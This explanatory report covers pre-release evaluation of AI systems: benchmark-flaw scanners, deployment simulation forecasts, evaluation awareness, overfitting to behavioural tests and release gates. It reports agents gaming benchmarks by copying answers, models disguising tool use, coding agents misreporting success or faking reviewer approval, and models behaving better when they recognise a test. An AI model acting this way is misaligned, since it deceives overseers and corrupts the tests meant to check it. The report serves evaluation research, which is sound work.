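The scanners found real flaws in five widely used benchmarks. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent was supposed to run three programs and read the labels off the resulting graph, but it copied the labels from the code that draws the graph. In a SWE-bench Verified task, an agent found the programmers' own solution to the same bug in the project's history and copied it, including the comments.

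People reading a few transcripts at random would probably have missed some of these flaws. In Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, one task asked for a program that outputs a single digit, so a guess had a 10% chance of being right. In one transcript, the agent tried to pass by writing a program that always gave the same digit. Both scanners flagged that transcript. Someone reading ten of the 85 transcripts at random would have had a 12% chance of seeing it.

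The human grades used to measure the scanners have weaknesses too. The reviewers could see the scanners' output, which may have biased their grades towards it. They also disagreed about some cases. In one, an agent testing a website's security already knew the site's secret key, apparently from training, and it was unclear whether this was cheating or a fair use of public information. Mohl and colleagues recommend that people check the scanners' flags, and they do not think scanners can prove a benchmark free of flaws.

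The sensitivity figures are also uncertain because there were few real cases. With only ten examples of broken tools, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's sensitivity runs from 0.42 to 1. The researchers had planned for about 100 real cases of each flaw, which would narrow the margin to about 0.085 either way for a scanner with a sensitivity of 0.85. To find that many, people have to read about 1,000 transcripts if the flaw occurs in 10% of them, or about 10,000 if it occurs in 1%.

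Planting failures is an easier way to get examples, and Mohl and colleagues did this while developing the scanners. In some runs, they gave the agent the correct solution. Agents often ignored it and solved the task honestly, so the transcript contained little for a scanner to find. When the researchers told the agent to reveal that it had the solution, the scanners almost always caught it, but real agents rarely make it so obvious. A team that measured sensitivity on such cases would get a figure that is much too high.

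## Do test results predict what happens after release?

Even if a support assistant passes a large test suite and the graders make few mistakes, it may behave differently with customers, for three main reasons. Customers may send requests unlike those in the tests. The model may detect a test and change its behaviour. Or its developers may have trained it on the same kinds of test, which can raise its scores without improving anything else.

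### Replaying real conversations

One way to make test inputs realistic is to reuse real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this with a method called Deployment Simulation, which the company announced in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
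2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated search through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and freeze them. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

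A support team could replay 10,000 of last month's chats this way. If the new model made a false promise in 30 of its replies, the team would forecast a rate of 0.3%.

OpenAI discovered with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o that none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The search for unlisted misbehaviour addresses this weakness. Freezing the graders ensures that changes in the measured rate do not come from changes in the grading instructions. However, if a grader misses the same failures before and after release, a forecast can look accurate even though both it and the measured rate are too low.

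The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, other companies' products built on the models, and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those uses.

They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user to become emotionally dependent. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task.

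They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI already uses these prompts in launch decisions, but they cover only nine of the content categories. The other assumes each behaviour will be as common with the new model as with the previous one.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The researchers checked whether each method correctly predicted an increase or a decrease at each of three releases, for the nine categories that the Challenging Prompts cover. Of these 27 changes, 13 were by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of these 13, and the Challenging Prompts for seven. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the Challenging Prompts nine times, so both did little better than chance.

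Three of the six large changes that the Challenging Prompts got wrong concerned extremist content. Every model's share of unsafe answers to these prompts was 0.0%, so the test couldn't detect that the rate in real use rose, fell and rose again. The prompts could also get the direction of a change wrong. GPT-5.1 gave more unsafe answers than GPT-5 to prompts about violent wrongdoing (4.1% against 1.8%), but its rate in real use was lower (19.7 per 100,000 replies against 35.2).

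The simulation also predicts how common each behaviour will be. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
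| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| False statements about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in false statements about tools almost exactly, while assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have missed it. But on the last three rows, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the simulation.

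Over all 20 categories, the simulation did not significantly beat the assumption of no change. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed result. If p is the forecast rate and r the observed rate, the penalty is

−[r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)]

A lower penalty is better. Errors on common behaviours raise the penalty more than errors on rare ones. For example, forecasting half the true rate adds a penalty about 100 times as large for a behaviour that occurs 300 times in 100,000 replies as for one that occurs three times.

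The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher, and the test did not support the claim that the simulation is better (p = 0.66). Its large gain on false statements about tools almost exactly cancelled its large loss on invented facts. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

The simulation did better where behaviour changed a lot. It was closer than the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This is useful because large changes matter most in a release decision. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much, so it can't trust only those forecasts.

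The evidence for forecasts made entirely before release is weaker than the 12 out of 13 result suggests. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4, and these forecasts did not significantly beat either simpler method. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The new forecasts did better than the Challenging Prompts. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected an error that had made the Challenging Prompts look worse than they were. The correction reduced the simulation's advantage to six of nine categories (p = 0.047), and the researchers do not treat this result as confirmation.

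### Why some forecasts were wrong

In what the researchers call calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search. This first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT during this period. When the researchers later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, their automated search found the behaviour. This is encouraging, but finding one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence about how many rarer ones the search would miss.

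The simulation then underestimated the same behaviour in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21. It forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 because the behaviour appeared only about three times when roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations were replayed. Chance could explain a count that low if the true rate were 4 per 100,000, but not at the actual rate of about 35.

Williams and colleagues looked for the cause by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The user messages came from the same source as in real use, so any remaining difference from real use had to come from the replay itself. They also compared this replay with the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations, which showed the effect of using older conversations.

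The replay caused most of the largest errors. If it had reproduced ChatGPT perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT users. They have since fixed this, which should improve future forecasts, but they can't measure by how much until another release.

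Changes in what users send caused smaller errors. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, so the researchers think replaying only the most recent conversations may be better. However, OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, so not all of this variation came from users.

The method also replays only one reply per conversation, so it can miss failures that develop over many messages, such as an assistant gradually drawing a user into a delusion. The earlier replies all come from the old model, so the replay doesn't show how the new model would have influenced the user. In early experiments, simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those experiments may have included few failures of this kind.

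### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a replay of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no example. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have about a 90% chance of containing none.

A developer can try to forecast rarer failures by extrapolating from the riskiest queries, as Jones and colleagues did. It can also replay more of the conversations that seem risky, then weight the results to match real use. Neither method helps if the failure depends on something new. For example, if a support assistant gains the ability to issue refunds, last month's chats won't show customers trying to abuse this.

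After the release of GPT-5.4, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misalignment. They concluded that none occurred more than about three times in 100,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, and very likely at least ten times. But the conclusion also assumes that the search finds every behaviour that appears at least ten times, and nobody has measured whether it does.

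### Public conversations and agents

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the company tested a public substitute called WildChat. It contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 by volunteers who used free versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to share what they wrote. OpenAI replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

On average, forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would show more of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside group could use them to get a rough idea of which failures are common, but not to choose between two similar models.

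Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models. For six behaviours that are more common when a model uses tools or works on long tasks, such as claiming to work in the background, the average error was about 37 times as large as for the others. A few extreme misses probably account for much of this difference, since 95% of all the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. WildChat contains little of this kind of work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

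Some of the graders rely on the model's reasoning, which companies usually keep private. When the graders did not have the reasoning, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for cases where a model hid its uncertainty, since a grader may not be able to detect that uncertainty from a confident answer alone.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. A model from OpenAI judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models had also appeared in an earlier comparison using Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. This may mean that ordinary chats reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score mostly reflects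 ordinary failures, such as poor handling of uncertainty. The researchers don't know which explanation is right.

Public data on agents may help fill the gap. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, many from a public collection called SWE-chat. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading oversight, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved a change.

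Replaying agents' work is harder than replaying chats. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the files and websites it used may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the results of the tool calls. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services.

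The researchers tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used the company's coding agent, Codex. A model based on GPT-5.4 was given a real and a simulated version of the same session and had to pick the real one. Without the extra material, it picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own sessions, misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones. Another model might still detect differences that GPT-5.4 misses.

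### Can models recognise tests?

Realistic inputs also make tests harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete records of its own work as real use or tests. The tests included scenarios meant to elicit deception or cheating, programming tasks from SWE-bench, and competition mathematics.

GPT-5.2 classified 98.9–100% of runs in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

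The simulated conversations in this experiment came from GPT-5.2's own past use. Before a real release, a new model would instead continue conversations that contain an older model's replies. The new model might detect that it would not have written those replies, and this experiment does not show how often that would happen.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found that models rely heavily on a test's format. When its researchers varied the format separately from the context, the best open model had an AUC of only 0.622, where 0.5 is chance. Some of the models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, are small and old, and newer ones may be better at recognising tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' awareness of tests rose within months from almost nothing to near the level of US models.

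The researchers had asked GPT-5.2 for its classifications, so they also searched its written reasoning for unprompted mentions of being in an alignment test. These appeared in 26.8% of runs in the scheming scenarios, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. But nearly all the mentions in the scheming scenarios came from one scenario about sabotaging a safety test, which made up more than half of the runs. In eight of the 15 scheming scenarios, the reasoning never mentioned a test.

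A model can recognise a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified tests 72% of the time and mentioned being tested in 11% of interactions. A developer who counted only these mentions would have thought that awareness was falling.

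### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would in real use, in which case the test remains a good guide. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that several studies have linked models' mentions of being tested to more refusals and better safety scores. This link doesn't show that awareness caused the better behaviour, because a blatantly harmful request may both look like a test and be easier to refuse.

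Experiments that change only a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes work in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with being in a test. This changed the models' behaviour, but by different amounts and in different directions. A developer therefore can't assume that every model behaves better in tests, or correct test results by a standard amount.

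Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models behaved safely less often in the tests than in comparable situations in real use, which is the opposite of what many people would expect.

Telling an agent that it was being tested did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it what the test measured did. Success rates moved in opposite directions depending on whether the purpose it was given was right or wrong, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey in ordinary work. These results suggest that what a model thinks a test is for can matter more than whether it recognises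 that it is being tested.

A small experiment on a newer model gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a programming task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Claude Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

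The author calls this work very tentative, and the comparison uses a single task. But Claude Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most other tasks designed to tempt it, yet it still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark. If it behaves well mainly when a temptation looks like a test, tests with obvious temptations will make it seem more honest than it is.

Anthropic has looked for awareness of being tested inside its models as well as in what they write. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 used a judge to examine transcripts from an automated audit. In 43% of them, the judge found that the model's internal state represented the situation as a test and that this affected a choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were 32–36%. cheema objects that the report gives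 almost no estimate of how behaviour changed. The 43% figure therefore doesn't show whether the model would be more or less safe in real use.

Tests of ability can also become less reliable when the model recognises them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model recognised a web research benchmark and decrypted its answers.

### Training on behavioural tests

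When a model fails a test suite, its developers may train it on similar examples, which can either fix the underlying problem or only teach the model to pass the tests. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) presents a way to distinguish between these two outcomes.

The researchers used the CheckList suites for three tasks: judging sentiment, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. They trained BERT models on part of each suite, then tested them on new cases of the same properties. They also left each property out of the training in turn and tested the model on it. In a harder version, they left out a whole group of related properties, such as everything about negation.

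To avoid rewarding a model that passes the suite but fails on ordinary data, they combined the two results. If T is the average pass rate on the suite and D is the score on ordinary test data, the combined score is the harmonic mean

G = 2TD / (T + D)

which is low if either figure is low. The table shows this score, in per cent, for models trained first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and the suite.

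| Task | No training on the suite | Same properties, new cases | Property left out | Group of properties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Questions with the same meaning | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

Training greatly improved scores on new cases of the same properties in all three tasks. For properties left out of training, most of the improvement carried over for sentiment, but very little did for finding answers. When a whole group was left out, the model that found answers scored lower than it had without any training on the suite.

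Training a model on one property can harm its performance on another. For example, "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" does not mean the same as "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?". A model trained only on relationships like dating can learn that swapping the names never changes the meaning, and it will then get every question about lying wrong.

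Training on the suite alone in the second stage was much worse. One model's score for finding exact answers in ordinary passages fell from 84.6% to 3.8%, even though it did almost perfectly on the suite's questions with known answers. A model can pass invariance tests by giving the same answer every time, and a sentiment model trained only on invariance and directional tests labelled 95% of ordinary film reviews negative, when only 47% were.

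Models much newer than BERT can have the same problem. IFEval, a widely used test of whether models follow instructions, has about 540 prompts covering 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, which tests models on types of instruction they had not seen before, and found that most models had overfitted to a small set of types. IFBench has 58 types, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

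Training on a few properties can still help with others. *VerIF* (2025) trained a model on five broad types of instruction, including length and keywords. The model improved on most of the instruction types in IFEval, including some it had not trained on, but improved more on the types it had trained on. Programs and a language-model judge together graded its outputs during training, and leaving out either gave worse results on IFEval.

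Tests based on real failures may also be better at predicting behaviour after release. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running agent after several incidents and wrote new tests based on them. It reports that improving the agent's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But the company also added closer monitoring, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the tests.

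A support team can check for overfitting by keeping a group of properties out of training, such as all those about dates and deadlines. If the assistant improves on refund limits and identity checks but not on dates, it has probably learned little beyond the properties it trained on. Once failures on the held-out group start to guide further training, the team needs a new group for this check.

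## How are tests and reading combined in a release decision?

After testing a new version, a team can release it, hold it for more work, or release it to a small group first. A release gate is a rule that stops a release unless the version meets a stated condition, such as passing a particular test. Developers and official bodies have published plenty of advice on setting gates, but there is little evidence so far on how well gates work.

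### Tests that block and tests that inform

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, some of its safety tests could block a launch, mostly those concerning harm by malicious users. It used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress. A bad result on one of these informed the launch decision but did not automatically block it.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that some of the model's responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse. It largely dealt with this by changing the model's instructions in its chat app, and plans to address it when training later models. A gate that forbade any decline in the model itself would have delayed the release.

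*Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (Liang, 2026) proposes deciding before development which results will block a release. The team first writes down what the system must and must not do, how it will measure this, and who is accountable for the remaining risk. It then writes tests that the current version fails and improves the system until it passes. Liang's suggested gates include zero critical safety failures and no statistically significant decline on protected slices. Someone may waive a gate, but the record must show who approved the waiver and what risk remains.

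This is advice, and Liang leaves comparing it with other ways of working to future research. The "zero critical failures" rule also means little unless the number of tests is known. If a version passes 300 randomly chosen requests, the team can say only that it fails on fewer than 1 in 100.

### Regression tests

Anthropic advises teams to keep capability tests separate from regression tests. Capability tests cover tasks that are still hard for an agent, so its pass rate should start low. Regression tests check that the agent can still do what it did before, so it should pass nearly all of them. Once an agent reliably passes a capability test, the team can move that test into the regression suite.

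Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, such as those in bug reports and support requests. Liang would turn every failure that reaches users into a permanent test. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes a similar system at the video-editing company Descript. The system replays real users' projects whenever the model changes and reports quality, cost and speed in under six hours.

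A regression gate has to allow for chance. An agent that passes each of 50 tests 99% of the time will pass all 50 in only about 60% of runs. If a single failure blocked the release, the team would often hold back a version that is no worse than the last one. Instead, the team can repeat the failed test many times on both the old and new versions and compare the failure rates.

A regression suite can also be too narrow to show a decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that the company added to its coding agent in April 2026. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, so Anthropic released the change. When it later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction four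 days after releasing it.

### Two studies of release gates

In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) followed one marketing assistant through 38 test runs over four weeks. The gate had five measures, including response time, a safety pass rate of at least 95%, and source citations in at least 80% of the answers that needed them. A version passed if it met all five thresholds and was rejected if it missed any by a wide margin. People were to examine anything in between.

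The gate approved 36 runs and rejected the first two, in which only half of the relevant answers cited a source. Maiorano calculates that it would have approved those two as well without the citation measure. But the low citation rate is also the reason for calling those runs severe failures, so rejecting them is little evidence that the gate catches other serious problems.

Two people and a language-model judge then assessed 60 of the test cases without seeing the gate's results. The two people agreed with the gate on 67% and 63% of cases, with kappas of only 0.17 and zero. Some disagreement was inevitable because the gate failed 16 of the cases for slowness, which a reader cannot see in the text. More worryingly, the judge rejected nine of the 40 cases the gate passed, for faults such as cut-off answers and invented product features.

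In a companion paper, *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), Maiorano removed important safety rules from a system that handles support tickets. On two sets of 60 tickets, its score for following policy fell by 97 and 93 percentage points, and the gate stopped both versions. Almost any gate would catch a fault that large. The gate also stopped a version whose policy score had fallen by only two points, or about one ticket in 60. Chance could easily cause such a small drop, so this gate might also stop harmless updates. People did not check any of the verdicts.

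### Reading before trusting a score

Anthropic does not accept a test score until someone has read some of the transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research. A researcher then found unclear tasks and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the agent a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%.

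Reading can also reveal that a good result is misleading. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* reports that a new model seemed to beat its predecessor by nine points on a data-analysis test. An Anthropic engineer, Marius Buleandra, read the transcripts and noticed that the new model limited how many rows its database queries returned, a reasonable habit that happened to avoid a fault in the testing software. Arize says much of the gain disappeared after he repaired the fault.

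These are individual cases that developers chose to describe, so they show that reading can overturn a score but not how often it does.

### Staged release

A staged release gives a new version to a few users before everyone else. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its abilities had increased so much, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic said it hoped to offer similar models to all users once it had strong enough safeguards against misuse. After the Claude Code problems, it promised more gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more users.

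A staged release reduces the number of people a fault can harm, but it is a slow way to find rare failures. Suppose a support assistant handles 2,000 refund conversations a day and the new version gets 5% of them. If the new version makes a false promise once in 1,000 conversations, the team should expect one every ten days. User complaints may not reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic says it struggled at first to distinguish reports about Claude Code from normal variation in feedback.

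### Official guidance

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft that the agency published for comment in January 2026. The practices are voluntary and preliminary, and NIST says automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The paper tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample and to read transcripts, especially those of failed or odd runs. It says automated tests are particularly useful for screening, alongside periodic human review. It also warns that automating can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine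 can easily score.

This guidance mostly covers what models can do. The network leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which a team needs to estimate the risk of false refund promises. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it sets no pass mark.

Other official documents also leave that choice to organisations. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, describes how an organisation can design an assessment around its own objectives. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, but gives little detail about what this involves.

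### A release decision for a support assistant

Suppose a support team wants to release a new version of its assistant, which must not promise refunds outside company policy. The team will accept such a promise in at most one in 1,000 refund conversations. Its grader caught 80 of 100 known false promises, so the team estimates the grader's sensitivity at 0.80. By the rule of three, adjusted for sensitivity, the team needs 3 / (0.001 × 0.80) = 3,750 refund conversations with no confirmed failure.

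The team picks 3,750 recent refund requests at random, each from a different customer, and has the new version answer them. The grader's specificity is 0.99, so it will flag about 37 acceptable conversations. People read every flagged conversation. If all the flags are false alarms, the version passes this gate.

Now suppose one flag is correct, because the assistant told a customer with a non-refundable ticket that it would "make an exception". One failure doesn't prove that the true rate is above 1 in 1,000, but the team can no longer say with 95% confidence that the rate is below that, so it holds the release under the rule it set in advance. It fixes the fault, adds the request to its regression tests and draws 3,750 new requests, because reusing the old ones would test the fix on the same conversation that prompted it.

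A test that caught 80 of 100 known failures could plausibly have a true sensitivity anywhere from 0.72 to 0.88. A cautious team would use 0.72, which raises the required sample size to about 4,200.

### Dividing the reading

People can't read everything, as CAISI found when it searched its own tests for cheating, so the support team has to choose what to read. Dubois and colleagues advise sampling from both passes and failures and looking closely at borderline cases and cases where graders disagree. If a grader reports only the problems it finds, people should also read some of the outputs it didn't flag.

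The team could run a second grader and treat a conversation as disputed if only the second grader flags it. If there are 50 disputed conversations, the team might divide its reading as follows.

| Group | Conversations | How many to read | What the reading can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the main grader | about 37 | All | Whether any false promise is real |
| Disputed | 50 | All | Missed failures and unclear instructions |
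| Other unflagged | about 3,660 | 300 at random | Failures that no test covers |

At three minutes each, this takes about 19 hours, compared with 188 hours for all 3,750.

The random sample is a weak check on the grader's sensitivity. If the assistant makes a false promise once in 1,000 conversations, the team should expect fewer than four in the whole sample, and the grader will miss about one of them. The 300 unflagged conversations have only about a 6% chance of including a missed promise, so they can't replace the test on known failures.

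Reading the random sample can reveal larger gaps in the grader. If the grader misses a type of false promise that occurs in 1% of conversations, people reading the 300 sampled conversations have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. If they find even one missed promise, the team should hold the release, because the promise is a confirmed failure and suggests that the grader is worse than the team thought.

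### Testing many properties at once

The assistant must also meet other requirements, such as checking identities and keeping card numbers private. Suppose the team tests 20 independent properties, each at 95% confidence. If the true failure rate for every property is exactly at its limit, each has a 5% chance of passing anyway. The chance that at least one passes wrongly is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

To keep this chance below 5%, the team can divide the 5% by 20 and allow each property only a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly. This raises the number of clean outputs needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 from about 3,000 to ln(400) / 0.001, or about 6,000. If the grader's sensitivity is 0.80, the number is about 7,500. The same conversations can test all 20 properties if each conversation gives the assistant a chance to break every rule. But if the grader checks each property separately with a specificity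 of 0.99, it will raise about 1,500 false alarms across the 7,500 conversations.

The team doesn't need the stricter threshold if it releases only when all 20 properties pass in the same run, because a version that breaks any limit then has at most a 5% chance of passing. The 64% matters when the team treats each pass as final. For example, it might fix the properties that failed, retest only those and then release, so any property that had passed by luck would be released without another test.

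Requiring every property to pass with no failures can block a good version. Suppose the assistant breaks each of the 20 rules only once in 10,000 conversations, a tenth of the limit. In 3,750 conversations, the grader would be expected to catch about six failures in total, and the chance of catching none is only 0.2%, so the team would almost never be able to release this version. The team can avoid this by keeping the strictest gates for a few severe failures, or by deciding in advance to check more outputs and allow a small number of failures.

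### Severity and the tolerated rate

A team can set the tolerated rate by deciding how much harm it would accept in a given period:

tolerated rate = acceptable monthly cost / (conversations per month × cost per failure)

Suppose the company handles 60,000 refund conversations a month, a false promise costs it $150, and it would accept a loss of $9,000 a month. The tolerated rate is then 1 in 1,000. If revealing another customer's card details costs $15,000, the tolerated rate falls to 1 in 100,000, and the team would need 375,000 clean outputs. For a clumsy greeting that costs $1.50, the tolerated rate is 1 in 10, and fewer than 40 clean outputs would be enough.

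The costs are rough estimates, and some harms can't sensibly be given a price, but the formula still shows when testing becomes impractical. The company would do better to keep card details away from the assistant entirely.

### Small updates, new models and new uses

When a team makes a small update to a system it knows well, most of what it learned by reading earlier outputs probably still applies. It can run the old and new versions on the same requests, then read the pairs in which the grader's verdict or the assistant's action changed. It should still run the full automated test, since that takes little staff time, but it could read 100 randomly chosen conversations instead of 300. Readers would then have a 95% chance of seeing any given new type of failure that affects at least 3% of conversations.

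A new model can fail in unfamiliar ways, and the grader may make different mistakes on its replies, so the team needs to read more of the replies and measure the grader's error rates again. Dubois and colleagues also advise rechecking the grader whenever the team changes the model that does the grading. If the assistant starts handling hotel bookings as well as tickets, the old requests no longer represent what customers will ask, so the team has to read hotel conversations even if the assistant's model is the same.

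A short edit can have a large effect, as the word limit in Claude Code did. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. The team should judge the size of an update by how much the outputs change. If many more verdicts differ between the old and new versions than between two runs of the old version, the team should read as many outputs as it would for a new model.

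### Fixed gates or a reader's veto

Some people want fixed numerical thresholds to decide releases, and others want experienced readers to be able to block a release. El Filali and Bedar argue that test results should directly determine decisions such as release and rollback. They warn that without a clear record of tests and thresholds, accountability turns into informal judgement. Fixed thresholds are also harder to dismiss near a deadline.

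Fixed gates can reject good versions and approve bad ones. In the support example, an assistant ten times better than required would still have a 26% chance of failing the gate for false promises alone. The thresholds also depend on judgement. Maiorano set several of them somewhat below what the assistant already achieved, which helps detect a sudden decline but doesn't show that the usual level is good enough. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft warns of Goodhart's law, that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target.

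A reader's veto can stop failures that nobody has thought to measure, which is why OpenAI committed to letting readers' concerns block launches. But readers often disagree. In Maiorano's study, two people gave the same verdict on 83% of cases, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.36. Vetoes can also stop many good updates. If five readers each wrongly object to 5% of good updates, independently, at least one will object to 23% of them. Requiring two objections lowers this to about 2%, but a serious fault that only one reader notices will then get through.

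A team can use fixed gates for failures it knows how to measure and let anyone who reads outputs impose a short hold, say three days, to investigate other concerns. If the team can't define the problem when the hold ends, a named manager decides whether to release and records the reason, as Liang recommends for waivers. After a year, the team could use these records to check how often the readers' concerns were justified.
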